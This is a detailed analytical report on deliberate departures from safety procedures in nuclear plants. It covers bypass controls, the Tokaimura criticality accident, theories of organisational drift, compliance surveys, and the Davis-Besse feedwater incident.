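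ONR suggests a unique key for each function, so that an operator with the key to one channel cannot switch off its neighbour by mistake. Requiring the operator to get the key from a supervisor also prevents anyone from acting alone. The two-key system that Soviet officials introduced after Chernobyl serves the same purpose, as does ONR's suggestion of an independent check by someone with authority to halt the bypass. Such approval will stop a bypass only if the approver thinks it is a bad idea. It also does not guarantee that the bypass will end when it should, as the long disconnection of Chernobyl's emergency cooling showed.

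A time limit deals with that last problem. ONR wants a maximum duration for every bypass, built into the equipment where practicable, so that protection returns even if everyone has forgotten the bypass. Setting the limit involves a trade-off. NRC's *Issue 112* describes a proposal to let staff at Westinghouse reactors bypass a faulty channel for four hours instead of two while testing another, and leave an out-of-service channel untripped for six hours instead of one. Together with less frequent testing, this would have made a core melt more likely after a failed shutdown, but less likely after an unnecessary one. A limit too short for the work encourages people to break it, much as the short shackle did on the railway.

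Status displays and registers are for people who do not already know about a bypass. A safety system has no role in normal operation, and ONR compares it to the net under a tightrope walker, which can be removed without disturbing the walk. A plant with its protection off therefore runs just as it did before, and the next shift has no reason to suspect a bypass unless it appears on a display or in a log. One example from outside the nuclear industry is the register at the Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory. Staff who bypass an interlock there fill in a tag or make an entry in an electronic list, with a date for removal, and the list automatically emails the owner of the system. A register works only if someone makes the entry, and a lamp connected to the proper bypass switch may stay dark if someone uses a wire elsewhere in the circuit.

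Tests before equipment returns to service are meant to detect any bypass still in place. In a case reported by the NRC, staff at a boiling-water reactor left an electrical jumper in place after a planned test of equipment associated with radiation monitoring. As a result, the plant failed to maintain its secondary containment, an outer barrier against radioactive releases, while workers were moving irradiated fuel. The jumper served a purpose during the test but was an unauthorised bypass afterwards, although the cause was a lapse and not a violation. In a notice on jumpers and disconnected leads, the NRC advises that two qualified operators should independently verify the configuration and that staff should then carry out a functional test.

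A full test would also reveal a jumper that someone had deliberately fitted and left in place, but perhaps not soon. A bypass that starts on a random day goes undetected for an average of about two weeks if tests are monthly, or about six and a half weeks if they are quarterly. The test would not reveal a jumper that the crew had removed beforehand.

### Can a determined crew still do it?

A crew that agrees on a bypass and has access to the cabinets can probably get past most of these controls, except a well-designed interlock. It can supply both signatures, hold both keys and leave the register blank. The controls still help considerably, because they make a bypass slower and require more people to take part. Most violations are attempts to finish a job, and someone looking for an easier way to do that may give up if the bypass takes too much effort.

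It is less clear how far the fear of discovery deters people who still want to go ahead. A crew with something to hide may keep inaccurate records. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, operators failed to follow approved procedures during a loss of control over the coolant level in the pressuriser, and did not log the event accurately. The NRC also found that the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had allowed production to override safety, and proposed penalties of $903,471. The incident was not a bypass, but a bypass register would depend on the same kind of record-keeping. The North Sea study that Reason cited suggests that supervision and punishment explain much less rule-breaking than the work itself does.

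Designers can reduce the motive for bypassing safety systems by preventing unnecessary trips. ONR points out that when these trips are too frequent, staff come under pressure to restart the plant before fully resolving the fault, and stop believing that a trip signals real danger. Making sensors more reliable may therefore prevent more deliberate bypasses than requiring an extra signature to approve them.

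The number of procedure violations is unknown. After Chernobyl, NRC said it believed that violations were infrequent and that people rarely committed them knowingly, but that their nature and extent were "basically unknown". Its staff were to search incident reports from 1983 onwards, starting with violations connected to reactor trips or trip signals. NRC dropped this item in 2011, along with the one on bypasses. Even a completed search might have missed successful bypasses, the cases that matter most here, because they prevent the trip that would have led to a report.

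## Tokaimura in 1999 and the gradual departure from a licensed process

Workers at JCO's nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, departed from their licensed process for at least six years before the regulator found out. On 30 September 1999, three men there poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. It lasted about 20 hours, and two of the men died. Using that tank was new, but it followed a series of earlier changes to the process, some of which managers had written into the company's manual.

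### Two ways to prevent a chain reaction

JCO mostly processed uranium for ordinary power stations, containing no more than 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a small separate building, the company also made fuel material for Joyo, an experimental reactor that needed uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), this building was in use only about two months a year.

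When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reaction becomes self-sustaining, or critical, when on average one neutron from each split causes another split. A plant can prevent this by limiting the mass of uranium in one place, or by using tall, thin vessels, which let so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. Clefs CEA's *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001) explains that a vessel with the right dimensions is safe however much uranium it holds.

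JCO's licence relied on both methods. It limited each batch to 2.4 kg of uranium at this enrichment, and most of the vessels had a safe shape. The exception was the precipitation tank, 45 cm across and 61 cm high, where workers added ammonia to the solution so that the uranium would settle out. According to an official explanation in Fujino (藤野, 2002), *もうひとつの連鎖反応* ("Another Chain Reaction"), the tank's designers had to consider how the crystals formed, because this affected the quality of the powder. A jacket of cooling water around the tank also reflected escaping neutrons back inside. In this tank, only the mass limit prevented criticality, so safety depended on people keeping to it.

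### An order six times the limit

In the licensed process, workers dissolved uranium powder in nitric acid in a dissolution tank, purified the solution, and passed it through a narrow buffer column to the precipitation tank. They then baked the precipitate into pure powder. From 1986, the customer wanted a solution instead, so workers had to dissolve the pure powder again, but JCO installed no separate equipment for this step.

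The customer, the state-owned Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), also wanted 40 litres at a time, all at the same concentration. A uniform lot needed only one laboratory test, according to *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident* in the campaign newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo. Such a lot contained about 14.5 kg of uranium (Japanese Nuclear Safety Commission, *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee*, 1999), which is six times the mass limit.

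JCO's first answer was a method called cross-blending. Workers filled ten 4-litre containers, then moved a tenth of each into each of ten new containers. This kept the solution in small amounts, but each lot took a hundred measured transfers.

### How the process changed

| Period | Where workers dissolved the pure powder | How they made a lot uniform | What kept the mixing safe |
|---|---|---|---|
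| 1986–87 | Dissolution tank | Cross-blending | Small containers |
| From about 1993 | Steel buckets | Cross-blending | Small containers |
| 1995–96 | Steel buckets | Buffer column | Shape of the column |
| September 1999 | Steel buckets | Precipitation tank | Nothing |

Most accounts say workers began using buckets in about 1993, though one that Fujino reproduces has them in use by 1992. A plant manager said that dissolving the powder in a bucket took 30 minutes instead of three hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*. Buckets also avoided problems with the dissolution tank. A witness at the later criminal trial said the tank also handled impure uranium, so workers had to flush it with acid for two or three days before using it for the pure product. The powder also clogged its pumps. This evidence came from the defence, and Fujino warns that the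 public could not see most of the prosecution's documents.

The buckets are the best-known detail of the accident, but they did not cause it, because each held only one batch. A change in 1995 mattered more, when workers stopped cross-blending and began to mix whole lots in the buffer column. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, reports that they put as much as 16 kg of uranium into the column in 1995 and 1996. The uranium did not go critical because the column was narrow.

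In November 1996, according to the IAEA, JCO changed its written procedure to allow the buckets, which workers had already been using for about three years. Tsuchiya and colleagues connect this to *kaizen*, the Japanese custom of continuous improvement in which workers are supposed to take the initiative. At JCO, managers often revised the manuals after workers had changed their methods. The company did not ask the regulator to approve the new procedure, and its spokesmen later told the media that they had known the regulator would refuse.

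### The accident and its consequences

On 29 September 1999 the crew dissolved four batches in a bucket and poured them through a funnel into the precipitation tank. The next morning they added three more, and at about 10:35, when they were near the end of pouring the seventh, the solution became critical. The tank held about 16.6 kg of uranium, almost seven times the limit.

The radiation alarms sounded, but JCO had no alarm designed to detect criticality and no neutron monitors. Officials took hours to establish that the reaction was still going on. Early on 1 October, teams of workers drained the cooling jacket and blew out the remaining water with argon gas, which stopped the reaction at about 06:15. They then added boric acid, a neutron absorber they had to fetch from a site 10 km away. Hara (原, 2024) notes in *MAISアプローチによる東海村JCO臨界事故の分析* that nearby homes lay within the area of dangerous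 neutron radiation. The authorities lifted the evacuation about 56 hours after the accident.

The three men received estimated doses of 16–20, 6–10 and 1–4.5 gray equivalents, a unit that allows for the extra harm neutrons do. Without special treatment, a dose of around 5 gray equivalents would kill about half the people exposed to it. The man with the highest dose died on 21 December 1999, and the man with the second-highest died about four months later. The 24 employees who helped stop the reaction received much smaller doses, at most about 120 millisieverts according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's provisional figures. About 161 people had to leave their homes, and the authorities advised about 310,000 to stay indoors.

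In March 2003 the Mito District Court gave suspended prison sentences to six JCO employees, including the former head of the plant and the surviving member of the crew. It fined the company one million yen. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, the sentences were lighter than prosecutors had asked for because the court accepted that the defendants were not solely responsible.

### What managers approved and what the crew added

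Managers approved the buckets and the mixing in the buffer column, but it is less clear whether the company's safety staff did. Clefs CEA reports that JCO's safety group approved changes in 1993 and 1996. But NRC (2000), in a review for American fuel plants, found that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions had approved the revised procedure without the safety division. One person managed both safety control and quality control after a 1992 reorganisation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

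Managers also knew that workers were exceeding the mass limit. Fujino quotes a study of the operating records by Tanabe and Yamaguchi, who found that workers had regularly put several batches into the narrow vessels since the early days of solution production. Tanabe and Yamaguchi believed that managers knew this broke the licence but thought it safe because of the shape of the vessels. The managers were right about the column. The workers, however, had seen 16 kg of uranium go into a vessel without incident and had no way to recognise either the legal or the physical limit.

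The crew's last step, mixing the whole lot in the precipitation tank, was the only one that appeared in no version of the procedure. The men used the tank because it had a mechanical stirrer and because the column's drain valve was about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill containers. They also disliked the working conditions and wanted to finish early, because they hoped to train new colleagues, due in October, from the first stage of the process. Since 16 kg had been safe in the column, they thought it would be safe in the tank.

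None of the three workers had training in criticality. Two had never run this process before, and the third had only a few months' experience with it. They usually handled uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, for which the limit was 16 kg, and Clefs CEA concludes that they applied this experience to the Joyo order. But 16 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent contains 0.8 kg of uranium-235, while the tank on 30 September contained about 3.1 kg of uranium-235.

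Before they started, the men asked one of the company's experts whether they could safely mix the solution in the tank. The expert said yes, apparently thinking they meant low-enriched uranium. This makes the accident hard to classify as a violation or an error. Using the tank was a violation under ONR's definition, and the surviving worker later told the Japanese media that the crew knew their methods were illegal. Exceeding the mass limit may have been an error, if they believed the limit was 16 kg. They would probably not have gone ahead if the expert had said no.

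### What the licensing review had assumed

The government licensed the process in 1984, after a safety review that found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". The plant therefore did not have to install a criticality alarm, and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover it. According to the NRC, the Japanese regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992.

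The reviewers had considered whether workers would keep to the controls. At the trial, Mamoru Yoshida, a safety reviewer on loan to the government from PNC, JCO's customer, described their discussion. He had expected workers to check the concentration at the buffer column and to return the solution if they put too much into the tank. An adviser objected that once the work became routine and one person did it alone, both checks might lapse. The reviewers responded by adding another rule for workers to follow. Yoshida suggested applying the one-batch limit to the whole sequence, knowing that this would make the work much less efficient but thinking it would satisfy the adviser.

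The new rule may have been unworkable from the start. One batch took about 200 minutes to go through the sequence, which was hard to fit around shifts and meal breaks. Uranium also stayed behind in the pipes, and one witness estimated that workers had to put in three or four batches to get one out. A former JCO manager testified that Yoshida had understood, without anyone saying so, that the plant could not keep to the limit in practice. Defence witnesses had good reason to spread the blame, but the operating records support their main point by showing that workers normally processed several batches at a time.

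The adviser worried that controls might lapse through routine, and there is no sign that the reviewers considered whether a crew might deliberately use the tank for another purpose. The Nuclear Safety Commission judged that the review had concentrated on the design of the equipment and not on the details of the work. It recommended that future reviewers consider how people might depart from the intended conditions of use, and require designs that protect against such departures.

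Analysing ordinary mistakes, such as losing count of the batches, would not have filled the gap, because a crew that decides to mix an entire lot in the tank will naturally add all seven batches. As with Reason's shunter, the useful information was in the task, here the size of the customer's order.

### Could it happen in the United States?

In April 2000 the NRC judged a similar accident unlikely at American commercial fuel plants and saw no need to change its oversight. It based this partly on rules that Japan had lacked, including routine inspections and compulsory criticality alarms at plants handling enriched uranium. One American plant also needed NRC permission to restart any process idle for more than two years, whereas JCO had gone about three years without making fuel material for Joyo. After the accident, the NRC carried out special inspections at plants that handled, or might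 have handled, highly enriched uranium and found nothing that needed urgent correction.

The NRC's case is strongest for the use of buckets instead of the dissolution tank, which regular inspectors would have had several years to notice. They would have had less chance of catching the use of the precipitation tank, which began only the day before the accident. American plants also follow the double-contingency principle, under which criticality should require at least two unlikely and independent changes. JCO's process also had two protections, a limit on mass and the shape of the vessel. Workers had been exceeding the mass limit for years, so a single decision to use a different vessel removed the remaining protection.

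### Three accounts of drift

Tokaimura is a natural test for theories about how organisations move away from their own rules. The best known is normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had seen gas damage O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they studied the damage, found that some safety margin remained and classed the risk as acceptable, then used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned about the cold weather, but managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that NASA's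 staff had mostly followed the rules, and that their idea of what was normal had changed.

This describes JCO's managers fairly well. They too had a technical reason for accepting a departure, and years without harm seemed to confirm it. But NASA's engineers recorded their decisions in formal reviews, whereas JCO kept its new procedure from the regulator. The theory fits the crew only in part, because handling 16 kg at once had become normal for them but mixing a Joyo lot in the precipitation tank had not.

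In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described drift as migration towards the boundary of safe operation. In his model, an organisation must avoid bankruptcy, keep the workload bearable and work safely. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, which people often cannot see. Where a plant has several defences, losing one may have no visible effect.

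That last point explains Tokaimura better than anything in the other two theories, because the narrow column hid the loss of the mass limit. Tsuchiya and colleagues also find plenty of commercial pressure. JCO's sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. But Fujino cites a study that dates both JCO's record sales, about 3.2 billion yen, and the first use of buckets to 1993. Awkward work and an impatient customer therefore contributed more to the early changes than falling income did. The last step was not gradual, because the crew used roughly the same amount of uranium as before and lost the remaining protection by changing the vessel.

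Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, used the term "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain why two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews had become used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Snook argued that each group gradually adapts the written rules to its own work, which does no harm while the groups have little to do with one another. This becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on each other and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

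The expert's answer about the tank is a small example. It would have been reasonable for the low-enriched uranium that JCO usually handled, and neither side noticed they were discussing different material. But Snook's theory concerns local habits that other groups do not know about, and JCO's managers knew about and had approved most of the changes.

All three theories start with a rule that people once followed or a design that once worked as intended. JCO probably never had either. If the trial witnesses were right, the one-batch limit existed mainly to get the process through its licensing review, and workers would have had to break it almost as soon as they began making solution. That would make the departure closer to Reason's routine violations than to drift.

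### The objection from hindsight

Accounts of drift are easy to write after an accident, because the investigator knows the outcome and picks out the changes that led to it. If the crew had used the column again in 1999, the decision to mix lots in it might still look like a sensible improvement. Nobody investigates the plants where similar changes did no harm, so these accounts cannot show how often drift leads to an accident. Surveys of how often people follow procedures are a better source for that. Vaughan similarly argued that the warnings about Challenger's O-rings look clear now, but the engineers at the time saw them mixed with reassuring results.

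Some of the danger at JCO was visible in advance. The adviser raised it in 1984. In August 1992 the plant's deputy head wrote a confidential paper on crisis management, quoted by Fujino, which said that a criticality accident was improbable but could irradiate workers, lead to the loss of the licence and close the business. An analyst who visited in 1996 could have found that workers were mixing more than six times the permitted mass, and that only the shape of the column made this safe. It would have been much harder to predict that a crew would choose the tank three years later.

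## What surveys and field studies find about how often procedures are followed

Accident reports mostly leave out ordinary work, so researchers have studied it through questionnaires, recordings of crews in simulators and files of minor incidents. They have found departures from procedure almost everywhere they looked, but none of their figures is a violation rate that an analyst could use in a safety case.

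### A survey of the petrochemical industry

The most quoted figures come from a survey that Reason describes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. He says it covered 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England. About 80 per cent used procedures for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, 30 per cent for solving problems and 10 per cent for maintenance. His source was a personal communication from David Embrey, a human reliability consultant.

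Embrey's published account in *CARMAN* differs from Reason's. Embrey writes that the questionnaire went to "nearly 400" operators and managers, and he refers to several companies. He gives 75 per cent for safety-critical tasks and 80 per cent for quality-critical ones. His 10 per cent figure is for routine tasks, with no mention of maintenance. The other results match so closely that the two accounts almost certainly describe the same survey, and Reason's figure of 4,000 is probably a slip.

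Even on tasks where people said they used procedures, only 58 per cent had the document open in front of them. Embrey multiplies this figure by the rate of reported procedure use for each kind of task and concludes that about 43 per cent work from an open procedure on safety-critical tasks, 17 per cent when diagnosing problems and 6 per cent on routine tasks. This assumes that the 58 per cent applies to every kind of task, although people may well open the document more often for a dangerous job.

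Embrey found that 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers kept "black books", personal notes on how to do the work. When he asked why people did not use procedures, 72 per cent agreed that they preferred to rely on their own skills and experience, and 70 per cent that they assumed they knew what the procedure said. Fewer agreed that the procedures were out of date (45 per cent) or inaccurate (21 per cent).

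Embrey gives no response rate, and his consultancy developed the method that the paper recommends as a remedy. More basically, he asked whether people consult the document, not whether they depart from it. Operators can follow every step from memory or skip a step with the page open. Embrey thinks that experienced workers need step-by-step instructions in front of them for fewer than one task in ten, so the 57 per cent who do not have the procedure open are not all breaking it.

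### Rule-breaking offshore

The North Sea study of 182 people, which Reason also cites, did cover deliberate rule-breaking. Hudson and colleagues, some of whom carried out the study, describe the sample as operators and supervisors working for Shell companies. The factors that best predicted violations, such as poor planning, help to explain why some workers break more rules than others, but not how often anyone breaks them. Participants reported both their own attitudes and their own violations, so those who see themselves as rule-benders may have scored high on both.

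The result for supervision and punishment was weak, but Hudson and colleagues believe, in a point Reason omits, that Shell had already dealt with both in the North Sea, so further effort would achieve little. If everyone is closely supervised, supervision cannot explain differences between workers, even if it reduces violations across the whole platform. The study therefore does not support supervising people less.

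Hudson and Verschuur came closer to measuring frequency in an earlier offshore survey. About 44 per cent of respondents reported breaking rules recently. Another 34 per cent, whom the researchers called "wolves in sheep's clothing", had not but would have had no great difficulty doing so. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 71 people or a multiple of 71.

Converting the 44 per cent into a rate per task requires knowing how many tasks each person did in the period. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to break a rule on any task, with probability *p*, and that the tasks are independent. After *n* tasks, the share of people with at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.437, the exact figure, gives:

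| Tasks per person in the period | Violations per task |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 100 | 1 in 175 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,740 |

The same survey result is compatible with all three rates. In practice, some people break rules far more than others, which makes converting the result to a rate even less reliable.

### The study that the NRC planned after Chernobyl

Researchers at Battelle and the Pacific Northwest Laboratory screened more than 1,200 incident reports from January 1984 to July 1988 and found 707 cases in which a failure to follow procedures played a part. The results are in the NRC's *Summary of Chernobyl Followup Research Activities* (1992). The search was planned as part of the NRC's post-Chernobyl item on procedure violations, which the agency formally dropped in 2011.

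The NRC called all of these "violations", but most were errors under ONR's definition. The researchers classed 579 as inadvertent and 10 as wilful. They could not classify the other 118, either because there was too little evidence or the NRC had not investigated a matter that seemed minor. Deliberate departures therefore made up between 1.4 and 18 per cent of the cases. The lower figure is based on a strict test, because it counts only cases where the NRC found wilfulness on the balance of the evidence.

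Some of the 118 undetermined cases were probably deliberate. The undetermined cases tended to involve people skipping a step or doing something other than what the procedure prescribed, while the inadvertent cases more often involved a procedure that was ambiguous, inaccurate or not detailed enough. The undetermined cases were also more often correlated with poor safety performance at the plant, although the NRC did not claim that they caused it.

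The NRC could not say whether 707 was a large number, because nobody had counted the opportunities to break a procedure. Violations of emergency procedures, for example, were rare in the files, but those procedures were also rarely used. The NRC also thought 707 was an undercount, since the researchers had read only a small sample of the plants' own event reports and some violations would have gone undetected or unreported. No single violation in the files had led to a major event, but combinations of violations had accompanied significant events.

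Incident reports are a poor guide to intentions. Kim (2024), in *Reinterpretation of Behavior for Non-compliance with Procedures*, applied Reason's categories to events at South Korean nuclear plants since 2017. Where an investigation report identified no other influence on the behaviour, Kim assumed that the person had a personal goal. The most common kind of non-compliance served only the worker's personal goals and rested on a poor judgement of risk. Kim called the assumption conservative, but it must have contributed to this result.

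One of Kim's cases, a coolant leak at Wolsong Unit 3, shows how difficult it can be to tell an error from a deliberate departure. A supervisor sent a field operator to check that a pressure-equalising valve was open. The operator found a similar-looking valve with no nameplate and reported that it was the right one but was closed. The supervisor told him to open it. It was a drain valve, and reactor coolant escaped. Confusing the two valves was an error, but the operator may have chosen to go ahead without a nameplate, and the written record does not establish what he was thinking.

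### Crews in simulators

Researchers using a simulator can count every step that a crew might have changed. Park and Jung (2003), in *Comparing the operators' behavior in conducting emergency operating procedures with the complexity*, studied video recordings of 24 senior reactor operators at a South Korean plant training for emergencies such as a loss of coolant or a complete loss of power. The operators followed the written instructions in 74 per cent of 1,062 procedural steps, changed the order of the actions in 20 per cent, and skipped actions they had already done or relied on information they already had in 6 per cent.

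Park and Jung also scored each step for complexity and divided the scores into four bands. Operators departed from 31 per cent of the steps in the second-easiest band and from 18 to 21 per cent in the other three. The researchers suggest that an easy step is not worth shortening and a hard one feels risky to change, while a moderately complex step offers a saving with a predictable result. They inferred this explanation, which resembles Reason's balance sheet of gains and losses, from the pattern of departures. In related work that Kim summarises, Park and Jung found the highest share of departures, 41.5 per cent, among operators with 10 to 13 years' experience.

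Although one step in four involved a departure, many of these departures would have been harmless. Repeating a check from a few minutes earlier may add nothing, and changing the order of steps matters only if a later action depends on an earlier one. Park and Jung did not assess how each change would have affected the plant.

In *Operators' Recovery Behaviors from Noncompliance under a Simulated Emergency*, Choi, Park and Jung (2012) analysed nine training runs in which a steam pipe broke and a steam generator tube ruptured almost immediately afterwards. Supervisors sometimes missed a whole step or overlooked the notes and cautions printed with it. In some cases an operator at the control board noticed and carried out the missing step. The study did not distinguish steps that supervisors forgot from steps they chose to skip. This matters for a safety case that takes credit for colleagues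 catching omissions, because an operator who will correct a supervisor's lapse may say nothing about a step that the whole crew has agreed to skip.

In *Identifying resilience in proceduralised accident management activity of NPP operating crews*, Savioja, Norros and colleagues observed twelve professional crews in a simulated accident. All twelve followed the emergency procedure, but they acted differently from one another.

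Simulator studies have their own bias, because crews in training know that instructors are watching and may follow procedures more closely than usual. The crews also face no pressure to generate electricity or meet a maintenance deadline, so one of the main motives for breaking a rule is missing.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Safety researchers call the task as procedures and analysts describe it "work-as-imagined", and the task as people perform it "work-as-done". The two can differ without any violation, as with Savioja's crews, because no procedure specifies everything. According to Embrey, they diverge in the process industries because technical specialists with little hands-on experience often write the procedures, and because companies rarely have a system for updating procedures as working practices change.

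The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel offers a more general explanation in *The ETTO Principle* (2009), named for the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Thoroughness means taking the time to make sure that conditions are right and the action will work, while efficiency means using as little time and effort as possible. People rarely have enough time to be completely thorough, so they save time and effort where it seems safe, for instance when something looks normal or when somebody else will check it later.

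When several people each reduce their effort slightly, the combined effect can be large. Suppose two inspectors check the same valve, and each would miss one fault in 100 when working thoroughly. If their misses are independent, one fault in 10,000 gets past both. Now suppose each hurries because they are relying on the other's check. If each now misses one fault in five, one in 25 gets past both, which is 400 times as many. Each inspector's decision is reasonable, and neither has necessarily broken a written rule.

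Hollnagel argues that the same trade-offs also explain why work normally goes well. He is a leading figure in resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people and organisations adjust to changing conditions. He contrasts the usual aim of having as few things as possible go wrong (Safety-I) with the aim of having as many things as possible go right (Safety-II). The trade-off describes behaviour more convincingly than it predicts it. Like accounts of drift, it is easy to apply after an accident, but an analyst needs to know in advance which check people will shorten.

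### Does adaptation invalidate the safety case?

Resilience engineers argue that work usually succeeds because people adapt, since conditions never quite match the procedure, and that insisting on every written step could make a plant less safe. Some support comes from studies of the American nuclear industry, cited by Hudson and colleagues, in which most procedure problems came from people following a bad procedure. In their example, the writer of a quick test tells people to "open and close the valve" but wants it open again afterwards. People follow the instruction and leave the valve closed. In an emergency, departing from orders can also save lives.

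The opposing view is that departures matter because the safety case relies on compliance. HSE's *Revitalising procedures*, a guide for companies that manage major hazards, accepts a procedure as a defence only "if compliance can be assured", and asks whether it is reasonable to assume that everyone complies. If a crew has quietly adopted another method, it may be better, but nobody has shown that it is. The analyst's estimates of the time needed, the likely errors and the chances of recovery are still for the written method, which the crew does not use.

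A good record with the new method is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A method that fails once in 100 uses on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of working 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 successes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 100. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes, and a crew could use a shortcut for an entire career without reaching that number. At Tokaimura, changes to the procedure caused no harm for years, which hid the loss of one of the plant's two protections.

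The resilience engineers are probably right about how work gets done, but that does not justify a safety case based on a different method. The damage comes mainly from unrecorded adaptations, which companies can address. In Embrey's approach, workers from different shifts describe how they really do a task, compare the risks of each version and agree on one. Technical specialists then comment on it before it becomes the official procedure. HSE likewise advises companies to build quicker informal methods into the procedure if they are safe. One refinery that used Embrey's method reported faster start-ups and fewer pump breakdowns, though it had not yet finished a full before-and-after evaluation. The method suits habits that have lasted long enough for people to discuss them. It would not have caught Dyatlov's decision at Chernobyl to run the test at 200 MW, which he made during a single night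 shift.

### What an analyst can take from the figures

For a probabilistic safety analysis, a violation rate would be the number of times people deliberately defeated a particular safety action, divided by the number of times the action was due. Park and Jung come closest to measuring this, because they counted every step. But using their 26 per cent as a probability of failure would treat a harmless change in the order of steps the same as never starting an emergency pump. The NRC's figures show what share of reported failures may have been deliberate, and Embrey's show how many people open the procedure document.

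The evidence is still strong enough to rule out a violation rate of zero, a common assumption that analysts in effect make when they enter no figure for violations. The studies also suggest looking first at moderately complex steps that experienced staff know well, and at jobs that workers say they could not finish by following the procedure to the letter. Repeating the same questionnaire at one plant could show whether compliance is improving there, even if the absolute figures are unreliable.

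A company could measure how often people depart from the procedure for one important task by watching them do it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred, it would need to observe about 300 performances with no departures. For a task done once a quarter, that would take 75 years, and being observed might change what people do.

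## Davis-Besse in 1985 and how risk models treat intentional departures

Analysts have no reliable violation rate to put into a risk model, so they must either estimate one or leave deliberate departures out. An estimate would have to cover cases like the incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985. The plant lost the entire water supply to its steam generators, and the shift supervisor put off an emergency cooling method that would have contaminated the building around the reactor. He probably did not know that the plant had reached the point at which the procedure required him to use it.

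### Twelve minutes without feedwater

In a pressurised water reactor like the one at Davis-Besse, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the steam generators still need feedwater. Without it, the steam generators in a plant of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

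NRC investigators interviewed the crew within days and set out the sequence of events in *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985). At 01:35, with the reactor at 90 per cent power, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Valves in the main steam lines then closed for no valid reason and cut off steam to the turbine that drove the other pump. That pump ran on leftover steam for a few more minutes and had stopped delivering water by about 01:40.

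The plant had two auxiliary pumps for this situation, both also driven by steam. An operator tried to start them slightly before the automatic signal, but pressed the wrong two of ten similar buttons. Those two buttons signalled a steam leak in both steam generators, so the control system shut off the auxiliary supply to both. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. By then both pumps had run too fast and tripped, and two valves that should have reopened stayed shut. By 01:44 the crew had tried everything it could from the control room.

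Staff ran to the pumps and valves, although the company had a rule against running. This was the clearest deliberate breach of a rule that night, and it helped. Meanwhile the assistant shift supervisor went to start a smaller electric pump that needed no steam. Until January 1985 an operator could have started this pump with one switch in the control room. The plant had since closed four of the pump's valves and removed its fuses, because a burst in its pipework could have damaged the auxiliary pumps. He restored the pump in about four minutes, while other operators who had walked through the job needed 15 to 20.

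Water from the electric pump reached one steam generator at 01:51:30, and the auxiliary pumps were delivering by 01:55. The reactor's cooling water had reached about 311 °C, roughly 23 °C above its normal post-shutdown temperature. The plant suffered no major damage and released no abnormal radioactivity. The investigators counted twelve malfunctions in about half an hour and attributed the incident to the company's superficial care of its equipment. NRC's *Issue 122*, which lists the follow-up work, starts with the reliability of the auxiliary feedwater system.

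### The decision to wait

If both steam generators were dry and there was no feedwater, the procedure required a method called feed and bleed. Operators pump water directly into the reactor's cooling circuit and let hot water escape through valves into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. This cools the core but spills radioactive water, and the cleanup would have kept the plant shut for days.

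The procedure defined a steam generator as dry when its water level fell below 8 inches, or when its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and still falling. By 01:48:51 both steam generators met the pressure criterion. Feedwater did not arrive for another 2 minutes and 39 seconds, and the supervisor did not start feed and bleed.

The operator at the feedwater controls twice suggested feed and bleed to the supervisor. The operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump was not feeding a steam generator within a minute. But the supervisor expected feedwater to return at any moment, and he was reluctant to release reactor water because of the clean-up and the long shutdown. He told the investigators that feed and bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had wanted to wait until the procedure required it.

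By then the procedure did require it, but the crew could not easily tell. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made 8 inches hard to read, and no recorder showed whether the pressure was falling. A computer display could have shown both trends, but both of its channels were out of order, and operators no longer relied on it because it often failed. The assistant shift supervisor, who had been reading the procedure aloud, had opened it at the right section but then left the desk to find out why the auxiliary system had failed. The investigators concluded that apparently nobody in the control room fully realised that the steam generators were dry.

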